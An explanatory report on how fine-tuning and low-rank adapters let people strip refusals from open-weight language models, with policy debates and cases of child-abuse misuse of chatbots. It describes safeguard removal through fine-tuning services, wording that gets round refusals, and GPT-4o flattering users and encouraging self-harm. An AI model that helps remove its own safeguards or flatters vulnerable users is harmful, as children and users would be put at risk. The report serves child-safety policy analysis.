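# Fine-tuning openly available language models: the risks to child safety and the controls proposed

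## Open language models, fine-tuning and child sexual abuse material

An open-weight language model is an AI model that generates text and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers release such models for research and business, and people adapt them for ordinary purposes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. People usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Someone who wants a model that writes sexual material about children or helps in exploiting them can use the same method, on a private machine where the developer can't see it. Image and video generators raise the same problem, and their abuse is better documented.

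### From pretraining to refusals

A GPT-style model writes by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one), adding it to the text and predicting again. GPT began as the name of a series of models from OpenAI, and Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and many other developers build models on the same principle. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter, and a large model has billions of these weights.

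Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. After enough repetitions the weights encode grammar, facts and styles of writing. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train.

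After pretraining, a language model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good answers, and use rewards and penalties to favour the outputs that people prefer. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, including requests for sexual content about children. Some developers also remove harmful material from the data before training. OpenAI filtered harmful text out of the gpt-oss pretraining data, focusing mostly on hazardous biology. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company removes abuse material from its training data and reports the material it confirms.

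A language model's refusals are stored in the same weights as its grammar and general knowledge, so further training can weaken them. How easily they weaken depends on the model's tamper resistance, which is the degree to which its safeguards survive later changes to its weights.

### What releasing the weights means

Releasing a model's weights means publishing the file of numbers that makes up the model. For gpt-oss-120b, that file is 60.8 GiB, and the model fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory, which many home computers have.

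Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access to models, from those that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to those with public weights, training data and code. Most open-weight models are not strictly open source, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. Fine-tuning services also fall within this range. The company trains a model on a customer's data and lets the customer use the result, but keeps the parameters. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary where the public can download the weights. If the weights are not public, a developer can still update filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model or shut it down.

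There are serious arguments for releasing a model's weights. Few universities or small firms could afford to train a leading model, but open weights let them build on one. Open release also lets more researchers look for flaws. Users with sensitive data, such as clinics, can run the model on their own machines and send nothing to a third party, though offenders can use the same privacy to hide what they do. Bengio and colleagues report that some policy discussions therefore focus on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with other tools.

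### Four ways to change what a model does

The lightest way to customise a model is by prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. Someone gives the model a role or standing instructions in text, such as to answer as a hotel receptionist or to keep replies short. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank such instructions by source, with the system's operator first, then the application's developer, then the user. The model keeps its refusal training, although users sometimes find wording that gets round it. Closed services also allow customisation by prompt, and their operators can read the instructions.

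Full fine-tuning changes the weights throughout the model. The person supplies pairs of texts, an input *x* and a desired output *y*, and the training adjusts the weights to make the desired outputs more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the quantity to maximise as

Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎),

where the sum runs over every token of every desired output, and each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the right token after the input and the tokens before it. This is pretraining again in miniature, with chosen examples. The model that someone starts from is the base model (developers also use that phrase more narrowly, for a model fresh from pretraining). The drawback is bulk, since each new version has as many parameters as the original.

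An adapter is a small file of added parameters that changes the base model's behaviour while the original parameters stay fixed. The most common type is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced.

Some people alter a released model solely to stop it from refusing requests, and they may then publish the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Anyone who downloads one of these models can use it without knowing how to train one.

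An adapted model is a released model whose parameters someone other than its developer has changed, whether by fine-tuning, by an adapter or by removing its refusals. Giving a model a new prompt does not make it an adapted model. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because a chatbot that plays a disturbing character may run on an adapted model or on an unchanged one with a paragraph of instructions, and its conversations alone may not show which.

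### Why adapters are cheap

A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Take one matrix, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning would adjust all of them. Hu and colleagues freeze W and train a correction to it:

W' = W + BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix with 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and A is a short, wide one with *r* rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplied together they produce a full table of 4,096 by 4,096, so the correction can reach every entry of W. What it cannot do is change the entries independently, and the number *r*, the rank, sets how rich a pattern of changes it can express. At rank 8 the sum is short:

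- B holds 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers.
- A holds 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers.
- Together they hold 65,536, which is one 256th of 16,777,216, or about 0.4%.

In general, an adapter trains *r* × (inputs + outputs) numbers for a matrix that holds inputs × outputs numbers, according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). The number trained grows much more slowly than the size of the matrix, so the reduction is greatest for the largest models. Training begins with B at zero, which makes W' equal to W, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model and gradually diverges from it.

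Hu and colleagues conjectured that such a small correction can be enough because the change a model needs for a new task is itself simple, and their tests supported this. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, a model with 125 million parameters averaged 86.4 after full fine-tuning and 87.2 with an adapter of 0.3 million parameters. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. The tests covered ordinary language tasks and show what resources the method needs and how well it works in general.

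Adjusting fewer parameters also reduces the memory and storage needed. During training, a computer must keep running records for each parameter it adjusts, but not for frozen ones. For GPT-3, the memory required for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file stored for each new version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. A hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

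Adapters spread quickly as a result. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that by 2023 people had made hundreds of thousands of them for language and image models. The technique remains routine in lawful work. For example, *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) presents it as a way to specialise a model in industrial 3D printing. An adapter does nothing without its base model, but its owner can add BA to W once, save the result and share what looks like an ordinary full-sized model. A model host, a platform where users upload and download models and adapters, may therefore carry the same modification in either form.

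Fine-tuning takes few resources, so more offenders can do it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that offenders can train adapters on consumer computers, share the small files easily and use them offline. The report's evidence comes mainly from image generation, but the arithmetic above is the same for text.

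### What a developer gives up on release

A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls every use of it. Casper and colleagues list the powers this gives the company, and OpenAI describes using several of them in its child-safety work.

| Control | On a closed service | Once the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account checks | The operator can establish who a customer is before giving access | Anyone with a copy can run the model without an account |
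| Monitoring | Software and human reviewers look for abuse in requests and uploads | Requests and answers stay on the user's machine |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block harmful requests and answers | The user can switch off any filter supplied with the model |
| Bans | The operator closes accounts and looks for people who come back under new ones | There is no account to close |
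| Correction and recall | The operator can patch the model, restore an earlier version or withdraw it | Existing copies go on working, and their owners can ignore updates |
| Reports to authorities | The operator can send evidence tied to an account | The developer has no evidence to send |

On its closed service, OpenAI checks uploads by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material. It also uses a classifier from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, to catch material nobody has catalogued. A human expert reviews cases that a classifier flags. The company warns developers of applications built on its models when their users attempt abuse, and bans developers who let a pattern of such attempts continue.

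The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American body that works with law enforcement. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, up from the 75,027 that OpenAI gave for the first half of 2025. Neither figure is a count of offenders, since one user or one file can lead to several reports, and the 69% rise could reflect more customers or better detection as much as more abuse. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that providers include account identifiers, the prompt, the file itself, times and, where lawful, location in their reports. When someone runs a downloaded model offline, no provider holds any of this information.

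The starkest difference is that a developer can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from a single host when they wrote, and which OpenAI could not have recalled. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access, even if attackers fine-tune the model to bypass its refusals.

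Closed services can still be misused. Internet Watch Foundation analysts found offenders who hid their purpose and got technical help from closed chatbots in running open image generators. Some controls also remain possible after a model is released. A business that offers an open-weight model through its own website can check accounts, filter outputs and file reports as a closed service does, and a model host can delete a harmful upload. Bengio and colleagues consider deletion a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to anyone who saved a copy. A user escapes all of these controls only by running the model privately, which offenders have the most reason to do. The Foundation's analysts have seen offenders on dark-web forums warn one another against using cloud services for fear that their activity could be traced.

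### Child sexual abuse material and three kinds of abusive system

Child-protection bodies and many police forces now prefer the term "child sexual abuse material", or CSAM, to "child pornography", because the older phrase suggests consent and a legitimate genre. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Child sexual abuse material vs 'child porn'* defines CSAM as images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. ECPAT, an international network against child sexual exploitation, produced its *Terminology Guidelines* (2025) with more than 40 other contributors. The guidelines reserve the term for material that depicts sexual abuse or focuses on a child's genitals, and use "child sexual exploitation material" for the wider range of content that sexualises children. They use "material" rather than "images" to include audio recordings and written stories.

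*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes AI-generated CSAM as "wholly or partially synthetic". A partly synthetic image may use a real child's face or alter a record of real abuse. Whether generated images or written text legally count as CSAM depends on the jurisdiction.

Evidence on AI-generated child sexual abuse material depends on how the material is defined. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. It works on visual material and does not count text, so the absence of text from that figure does not mean that abusive text is rare.

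Systems that produce written or role-played sexual content about children are the closest to what a language model ordinarily does. OpenAI reports users who try to get its models to engage in fiction or role-play of this kind, sometimes while uploading abuse material. Foundation analysts have found companion chatbots (products that simulate a continuing relationship) modelled as children. Because the text these systems produce is itself abusive, a filter on their output could detect it.

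Misuse is harder to filter when a model helps an offender approach or coerce a child. Grooming means building a child's trust to manipulate them, for instance into sending explicit images. Sexually coerced extortion means blackmailing a child for more images or for money. A model can draft messages for either purpose, and a friendly message to a thirteen-year-old may be abusive only because of the sender's intent, without containing any sexual words. OpenAI warns that AI can let offenders groom children across many platforms at once. Companion products that steer a child into sexual conversation pose a related danger, even when no offender is involved.

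Systems that produce images or video mostly use a separate class of model, which generates pictures from text descriptions or other pictures. Fine-tuning and adapters work on these models as they do on language models, and investigators have documented their adaptation for abuse better than that of language models. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.

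During two months of 2025, the Foundation acted on 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM on a single chatbot website. The images illustrated the available characters and appeared in the chatbots' galleries. The Foundation's analysts could not establish whether the chatbots had generated the images, because testing the chatbots was outside its legal remit.

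## Three views on who should prevent the abuse

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so either they prevent abuse before release or someone else has to prevent it afterwards. Child-protection organisations say developers must build in protection before release. Defenders of open models reply that restricting open weights is misdirected, because fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models and safety research needs open ones. The UK government's new criminal offence applies to people who adapt and supply abusive models, but not to developers of general models. Most of this debate is about images, and parts of it do not apply well to text.

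### Protection before release

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) bases its case on the history of the internet. The builders of early networks planned for hostile misuse, it says, but sexual harm to children did not enter the wider discussion until the 1990s. Companies have been adding protection to existing services ever since. In 2023 the reports reaching the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children still contained more than 100 million files of abuse material and related content. Thorn wants AI companies to avoid the same delay by practising "safety by design", which means considering possible harm to children when they collect a product's data, train it, release it and maintain it. Thorn argues that offenders will test what a model can produce if developers don't.

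Thorn asks developers of both open and closed models to prevent abuse, but some of the measures it recommends differ. It lists checking users' prompts and the model's answers only for closed organisations, which can do this because they run the service. It advises developers of open models to keep depictions of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. A model trained on both can sometimes combine them to produce abuse material, even if its training data contained none.

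The reason for this advice is that nobody can recall a file once it is published. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's vice president of data science when she co-wrote Ó Ciardha et al. (2025), told Bloomberg that the lack of oversight on a private machine makes offenders feel safe (Tangermann, 2026, *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*).

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that a developer "foreseeably" contributes to harm it could have reduced if it trains a photorealistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual content, adds too few safeguards after training and then publishes the weights. They call the harm foreseeable because experience with image generators from 2022 onwards had shown what would follow, and they don't accuse the developer of wanting the abuse. Their evidence includes a comparison of three generations of one image model, in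 which the generation trained on filtered data attracted far less sexual use. They add that a handful of developers and hosts supply a much larger number of people who modify models and build applications on them, so decisions by those few affect all the later models and applications.

Licence terms can't prevent the abuse, because a developer can't enforce them on someone who is offline, and a removable filter can't prevent it either. Kamachee and colleagues therefore looked for stronger safeguards in the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video models. They found no mention of testing how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it for sexual content. They wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. They searched only English-language reports, and developers may have done work they never published, but outsiders can't check.

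Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that one careful developer changes nothing because abusive tools already exist. They cite a study of online piracy which found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though anyone determined to find a pirated film still could. They add that many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, whom a modest obstacle may stop, and that the first widely available tools shape the habits and communities that form around them. This reasoning is persuasive for casual misuse but much weaker for an offender who trades adapters with others and will spend a weekend getting one to work. The piracy figures can't show how much of the harm each group causes.

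In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation calls on the UK government to require companies by law to evaluate and safeguard their models before release. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, describes safety by design as a "non-negotiable standard". The Foundation also published a poll of 2,204 UK adults, in which 82% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe by design and 78% agreed that companies should have to test for harms before putting a product on the market. The questions, as the Foundation reports them, concern AI in general, so the results give little idea of how much open release people would give up for safety.

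Supporters of this view admit that it has drawbacks. Thorn accepts that removing too much from a dataset could make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Kamachee and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model what its developer left out. They also concede that releasing a model in stages is harder for academics and small firms than for large companies.

Thorn's advice about separating children from sexual content covers image, video and audio data but not text. A language model that helps a social worker, a paediatrician or a novelist has to know something about childhood, sex and manipulation, and a developer could hardly remove any of these subjects without harming those uses. For language models, protection before release therefore depends more on refusal training and testing than on leaving material out of the training data.

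### Restricting open weights as the wrong target

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the opposing case. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes about AI misuse in general and not about child abuse. The main reason people give for restricting open weights is that anyone can fine-tune the safeguards away. Gomes accepts this but argues that closed models have the same weakness. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of an open model from Meta and a closed one from OpenAI. They fine-tuned the closed model through OpenAI's own service, at a cost of less than 20 cents. A rule about who may distribute weights would restrict the fine-tuning of open models but would not stop people from removing safeguards through a company's service.

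Gomes thinks European regulation has the same gap. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Under the accompanying guidelines, someone who modifies a model has duties only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computation to qualify.

Gomes predicts that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative will push people towards informal copies, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can audit them. As evidence, Gomes cites an American prosecution over at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes also compares open weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s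 because anyone could copy the code.

Another argument against restricting open models is that it would be unfair to countries with little computing infrastructure. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs. For most other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to adapt AI to their own institutions without sending data abroad. Restriction would make these countries more dependent on a few foreign companies.

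Gomes would place controls in AI chips rather than in model files. New chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computation, tie the most capable models to registered machines, and check in periodically with an oversight body. An international agency, modelled loosely on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would set the rules. Companies that distribute open models commercially would be liable for foreseeable harm.

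Some parts of this argument apply to child abuse better than others. The experiment by Qi and colleagues shows that fine-tuning services need controls. It doesn't show that publishing the weights adds no further risk, because a service keeps controls that a developer loses on release. The evidence that restriction displaces users concerns chip buyers and office workers. Internet Watch Foundation analysts have found that offenders already prefer private machines to cloud services, so restriction can't drive them out of a supervised setting.

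The proposed chips would not address most of the problem either. Someone training a small adapter on a home computer would almost certainly stay below the threshold for recording, for the same reason Gomes gives against the European rules. Gomes also concedes that older chips without the new controls would remain in use for years, and that restrictions can reduce real risks in some contexts.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies more bluntly that a safety feature should not be left out just because someone could remove it. The article favours banning dangerous models that fail a government assessment, but acknowledges that many people think such a ban could not be enforced once copies have spread. It compares their objection to the claim that if guns were outlawed, only outlaws would have guns.

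Open-model developers make a more positive case. Thinking Machines, an AI company that released the open-weight language models Inkling and Inkling-Small, describes safe open models as public goods. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company argues that people who know a job should be able to shape the model they use for it, and that anyone can inspect and revise the assumptions trained into an open model. Without strong open models, it argues, expertise would be concentrated in a few laboratories. It adds that safety research also depends on openness, because researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only by studying open weights directly.

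Open models can also help protect children. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers written safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that other developers can use to screen content in their own products. Offenders can use fine-tuning to weaken a model's refusals, but OpenAI used it to turn gpt-oss into a filter that the maker of a small homework app can run for teenagers without building one from scratch.

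Thinking Machines doesn't defend releasing everything. It says that release is irreversible and that nobody should rely on refusals as a lasting safeguard once the weights are public. Before publishing Inkling, it fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested what they could do. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already pose.

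That conclusion provides little information about the risk of child abuse. The company tested its fine-tuned versions on tasks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An outside firm, Handshake AI, covered child safety, along with suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, in general testing of how the model treats vulnerable users. The company's account doesn't show how a fine-tuned Inkling would handle requests for sexual writing about children or for help in gaining a child's trust. Judging new models against existing ones also means that a careless early release lowers the standard for later ones, because each release that matches its predecessors passes and becomes part of the standard for the next.

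### Pursuing the people who adapt and supply abusive models

In November 2025 the UK government told the House of Lords that AI-generated abuse material was already illegal but that the fine-tuned models used to create it were not, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). This gap in the criminal law meant that owning or selling a model built for abuse was not itself an offence.

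The government's factsheet on the resulting law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes how offenders train ordinary models on large quantities of abuse imagery, or on pictures of one particular child, and how some make significant profits by selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found a single web page with links to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The new offence applies to what UK law calls a CSA image-generator, which is a thing made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

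This rests on the principle that blame should follow a person's purpose. Someone who trains a model on abuse images has chosen to make a tool for abuse, while the company that published the original model had many other uses in mind. The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The same Act's new offence for people who run online services also depends on intent. They commit it only if they intend to facilitate child sexual abuse, so a provider who doesn't know about the abuse isn't criminally responsible.

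A further, practical argument for criminal law is that it is the only control that still applies to a private machine, because the police can seize a computer that developers cannot reach. If possessing an adapted model is an offence, the police can also act without first finding images made with it.

The government expects developers to help prevent the abuse, but it prefers to permit and guide them rather than compel them. The Act provides a defence under which ministers can authorise organisations to test models for this capability. Campaigners asked for testing to be compulsory. Lord Hanson, the minister handling the bill in the Lords, objected that this would burden the National Crime Agency and the communications regulator, Ofcom, and would duplicate the Online Safety Act, which already covers illegal content online.

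Supporters of a duty on developers challenged the government in the Lords on 2 March 2026, in the debate that appears in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Baroness Kidron had proposed Amendment 209, which would require companies to assess whether people could use their services to create abuse images and, within 14 days, to reduce any risk they found. The National Crime Agency would hold companies outside the Online Safety Act to the same standard. Kidron welcomed the testing defence but said it permitted testing without requiring it.

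Lord Russell of Liverpool said that models designed mainly for abuse were only a small part of the problem and that other models were doing the damage. Lord Clement-Jones argued that Parliament had written the Online Safety Act for a world before generative AI, and that the Act's categories of service don't neatly cover the technology. Another peer pointed out that a statutory duty would help parents who sued for damages.

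The best objections concerned the mechanism. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, supported the aim but pointed out that companies would assess themselves. He asked what standard would apply, how a regulator would treat companies of very different sizes consistently, and what would happen if an assessment was superficial. Lord Hanson asked Kidron to withdraw her amendment in favour of a government one that would bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. Kidron replied that officials had told her the government's amendment would cover only chatbots, not the models underneath them. Her amendment lost by 121 votes to 145, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

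The vote decided the fate of one draft but didn't fix the weakness of relying on prosecution, which the police themselves describe. Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency, quoted by the Internet Watch Foundation, says that officers arrest nearly 1,000 people a month in connection with online child sexual abuse, but that policing alone can't deal with AI-generated material. Rance wants industry to stop the harm at source. Police usually arrest offenders after something they do draws attention, and an offender who never shares anything may go unnoticed. The offence also covers only images, so it doesn't apply to a language model that someone has adapted to write abusive stories or coach a groomer.

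### How far the views are compatible

Few people hold any of these positions in a pure form. Kidron wanted a duty on developers as well as the offence against adapting models. Kamachee and colleagues consider open models important for research and for spreading power more widely, and think powerful ones are probably inevitable. They argue that developers can substantially reduce the harm while still releasing open models, and they don't ask for a ban on open weights. To that extent, Gomes is arguing against a position that the main child-safety advocates don't take. Gomes also recommends safety evaluations before release and legal liability for commercial distributors, both of which Thorn's allies could support.

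Companies that build and host open models helped Thorn write its guidelines. Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* lists Mistral AI, a French developer of open models, among the participating companies. There is also some agreement on timing. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, from monitored use to hosted fine-tuning to open weights, and moving on only when the evidence supports it. Kamachee and colleagues recommend staged release for much the same reason. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions as models become more capable, perhaps limiting some weights to verified users. Conditions based on general capability may suit child safety poorly, though, because a small and unremarkable model can write a convincing message to a child.

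The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote a safety protocol with Thorn, which Thorn (2025) presents as a roadmap for both developers and model hosts. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, and that protection has to continue through distribution and use. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked in a written question whether the government would make the protocol's recommendations compulsory. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, described them as guidance but said that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

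Nearly everyone accepts that developers should test their models and that people who build abusive models should face prosecution. They disagree about whether the law should require the testing, whether a bad result should block a release, and who is responsible for the harm when a safeguard fails.

### The questions on which they part

The value of better protection on new releases depends on how much adapting a model adds to what offenders can already do. If they could get nearly the same result from an unchanged model or an older download, the protection would prevent little. Tangermann reports that Portnoff counts more than 500 open models in use for abuse material, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier, but the count doesn't measure how much each model adds. That may also differ between images, where an adapter can reproduce a particular child's face, and text, where a paragraph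 of instructions may sometimes be enough without adaptation.

Those who want protection before release have the most reason to care whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning. If a developer could make a model that resisted harmful fine-tuning and still learned harmless tasks, the case for requiring it would be strong. Kamachee and colleagues see promise in some recent methods for image models but describe most current ones as brittle. If none of them last, safeguards can still delay offenders and deter the less determined, but a legal duty would have to be justified by that smaller benefit.

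People also disagree about how much abuse model hosts and fine-tuning services can prevent. Most people find adapted models through hosts, so removing abusive ones should make a difference. But Kamachee and colleagues report that after one large host banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another host. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. A fine-tuning service is better placed to prevent abuse, but its controls matter less if customers it turns away can download an open model and train that instead.

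Lawful testing is also a problem, because a developer can't easily show that a model won't produce abuse material when producing it, even as a test, is a crime. AISI says most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. The new UK defence is meant to change this for organisations the government authorises. Kidron objected that a company can simply decline to use it. Compulsory testing would be no better without a workable legal route, and a test of the base model can't cover every version that other people will make from it.

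The last question is whom the law should hold responsible. It could apply to the person who uses an abusive model, to those who adapt, sell or host it, or to the company that trained the original, and it could allow civil suits as well as criminal punishment. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 Arkansas law that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. Gomes's proposal for commercial liability would not cover hobbyists who share adapters for free.

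For text, some legislators have been willing to extend liability to developers and suppliers. On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). In June, RPC saw no immediate risk for AI developers but suggested that they review their training material and test their safeguards rigorously.

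## How adapted text models are used and what harm that does

Researchers know much less about abusive text than about abusive images, partly because hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation assess only visual material. Most of the evidence on text comes from a dispute over one game, from journalists and from scans of badly secured servers. These sources rarely distinguish an adapted model from an unchanged model given a paragraph of instructions, or from one that runs where nobody monitors it. The difference matters because making models harder to fine-tune could only reduce abuse that depends on fine-tuning.

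### A text game built on GPT-3

In December 2019, the Utah start-up Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The first version used an openly released predecessor of GPT-3. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), players noticed in the early months that the game raised sexual themes unprompted and sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that filtered out suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that the filter improved the erotic writing because the model used more euphemisms.

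In July 2020 Latitude moved the game to GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and sold access to. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for sexual content but exempted Latitude. The next month Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned people not to judge GPT-3 by the game, partly because Latitude had fine-tuned the model on a specific dataset. The post is direct evidence that the model's parameters were changed. It doesn't describe the dataset, so it can't show whether the fine-tuning made sexual content about children more likely or whether GPT-3 would have written the same things without it.

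In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some AI Dungeon players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude, the game's developer, to act at once. Latitude's staff had already banned players they caught doing this. *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's own account, describes a choice between quickly building a filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude built its own and began testing it on 26 April without telling players, as Utah Business reported. Players complained about false alarms, such as a flagged mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and about Latitude's plan to have staff read the private stories that the filter flagged.

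Latitude declined to tell WIRED how many stories contained sexual content. A player who had found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand stories from four days in April and searched 188,000 of them. Of those, 31% contained words that suggested explicit sex. The search didn't single out stories about children, so the case shows that this misuse happened but not how common it was.

The dispute also showed how easily text generation can move to where a developer can't monitor it. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes Latitude's August 2021 announcement that the game would no longer block inputs that triggered OpenAI's filter but would pass them to Latitude's own models. Latitude's rules still banned sexual content about children. By then thousands of players had shown interest in a rival building on an open GPT-style model. A Utah Business reporter watched the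 rival's chat server grow from nobody to more than 6,000 people in a few days, before the rival had a product to test. Players gave privacy and creeping censorship as their reasons, so we can't infer from the number how many of them wanted abusive content.

### Role-play sites on open models

By 2023 uncensored chatbots had become a business. *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024), an article in Fortune magazine, draws on interviews with 18 AI developers and founders. Some early services ran on OpenAI's closed models and struggled to avoid its enforcement. In March 2023 someone leaked a language model that Meta had shared with selected researchers, and later that year Meta released a successor for general commercial use. Most of the interviewees building uncensored chatbots said Meta's models were integral to their work.

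One site offered more than 500 text scenarios involving sexual role-play with children, and these were its most popular. Users wrote the characters, and the founder admitted that nobody moderated the text. The site earned little as a catalogue of characters, but in July 2023 it started its own chat service on Meta's model, with subscriptions from $5 a month. By the time of the article, the founder put the whole site's annualised revenue, including revenue from lawful scenarios, at more than $1 million. The site advertised to people whom OpenAI had banned, which is good evidence that the operator saw a market in users turned away by a closed service.

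A character on a site like this is a written description that the service gives to the model before the conversation begins, so creating one customises the model by prompt. The article doesn't establish whether the operator had also changed the model's parameters. The site ran its model where Meta could not monitor it. Meta's terms of use prohibited sexual content about children, and a spokesperson said the company could revoke a developer's licence and report the developer to the police, but gave no example of it doing so.

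A hacker stole users' conversations from another companion service. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that many users had tried to generate child abuse material there. They customised the hosted service through prompts, and its operator stored their conversations in its own database.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) gives more detail on the third example, the chatbot website with 17 reports of abuse images. The charity's analysts first checked the site after a report from the public and saw nothing they could act on. They later followed a link from a social media platform to the same web address and found the abuse images, alongside chatbots that simulated sexual encounters with children. The analysts believe that the site had two versions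 and showed the illegal one only to visitors who arrived by a particular route. Regulators who check such sites by opening the front page could easily miss the illegal version.

Both the site's creators and its users made the chatbots, and visitors could use the site free for a limited time before they had to subscribe. Ordinary users probably made their characters by writing descriptions, and the Internet Watch Foundation didn't identify the underlying model, so the case isn't evidence that anyone changed the model's parameters. The foundation's analysts found the instructions used to generate the images still attached to the files, and concluded that whoever wrote them clearly intended to create abuse material.

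### What exposed servers revealed

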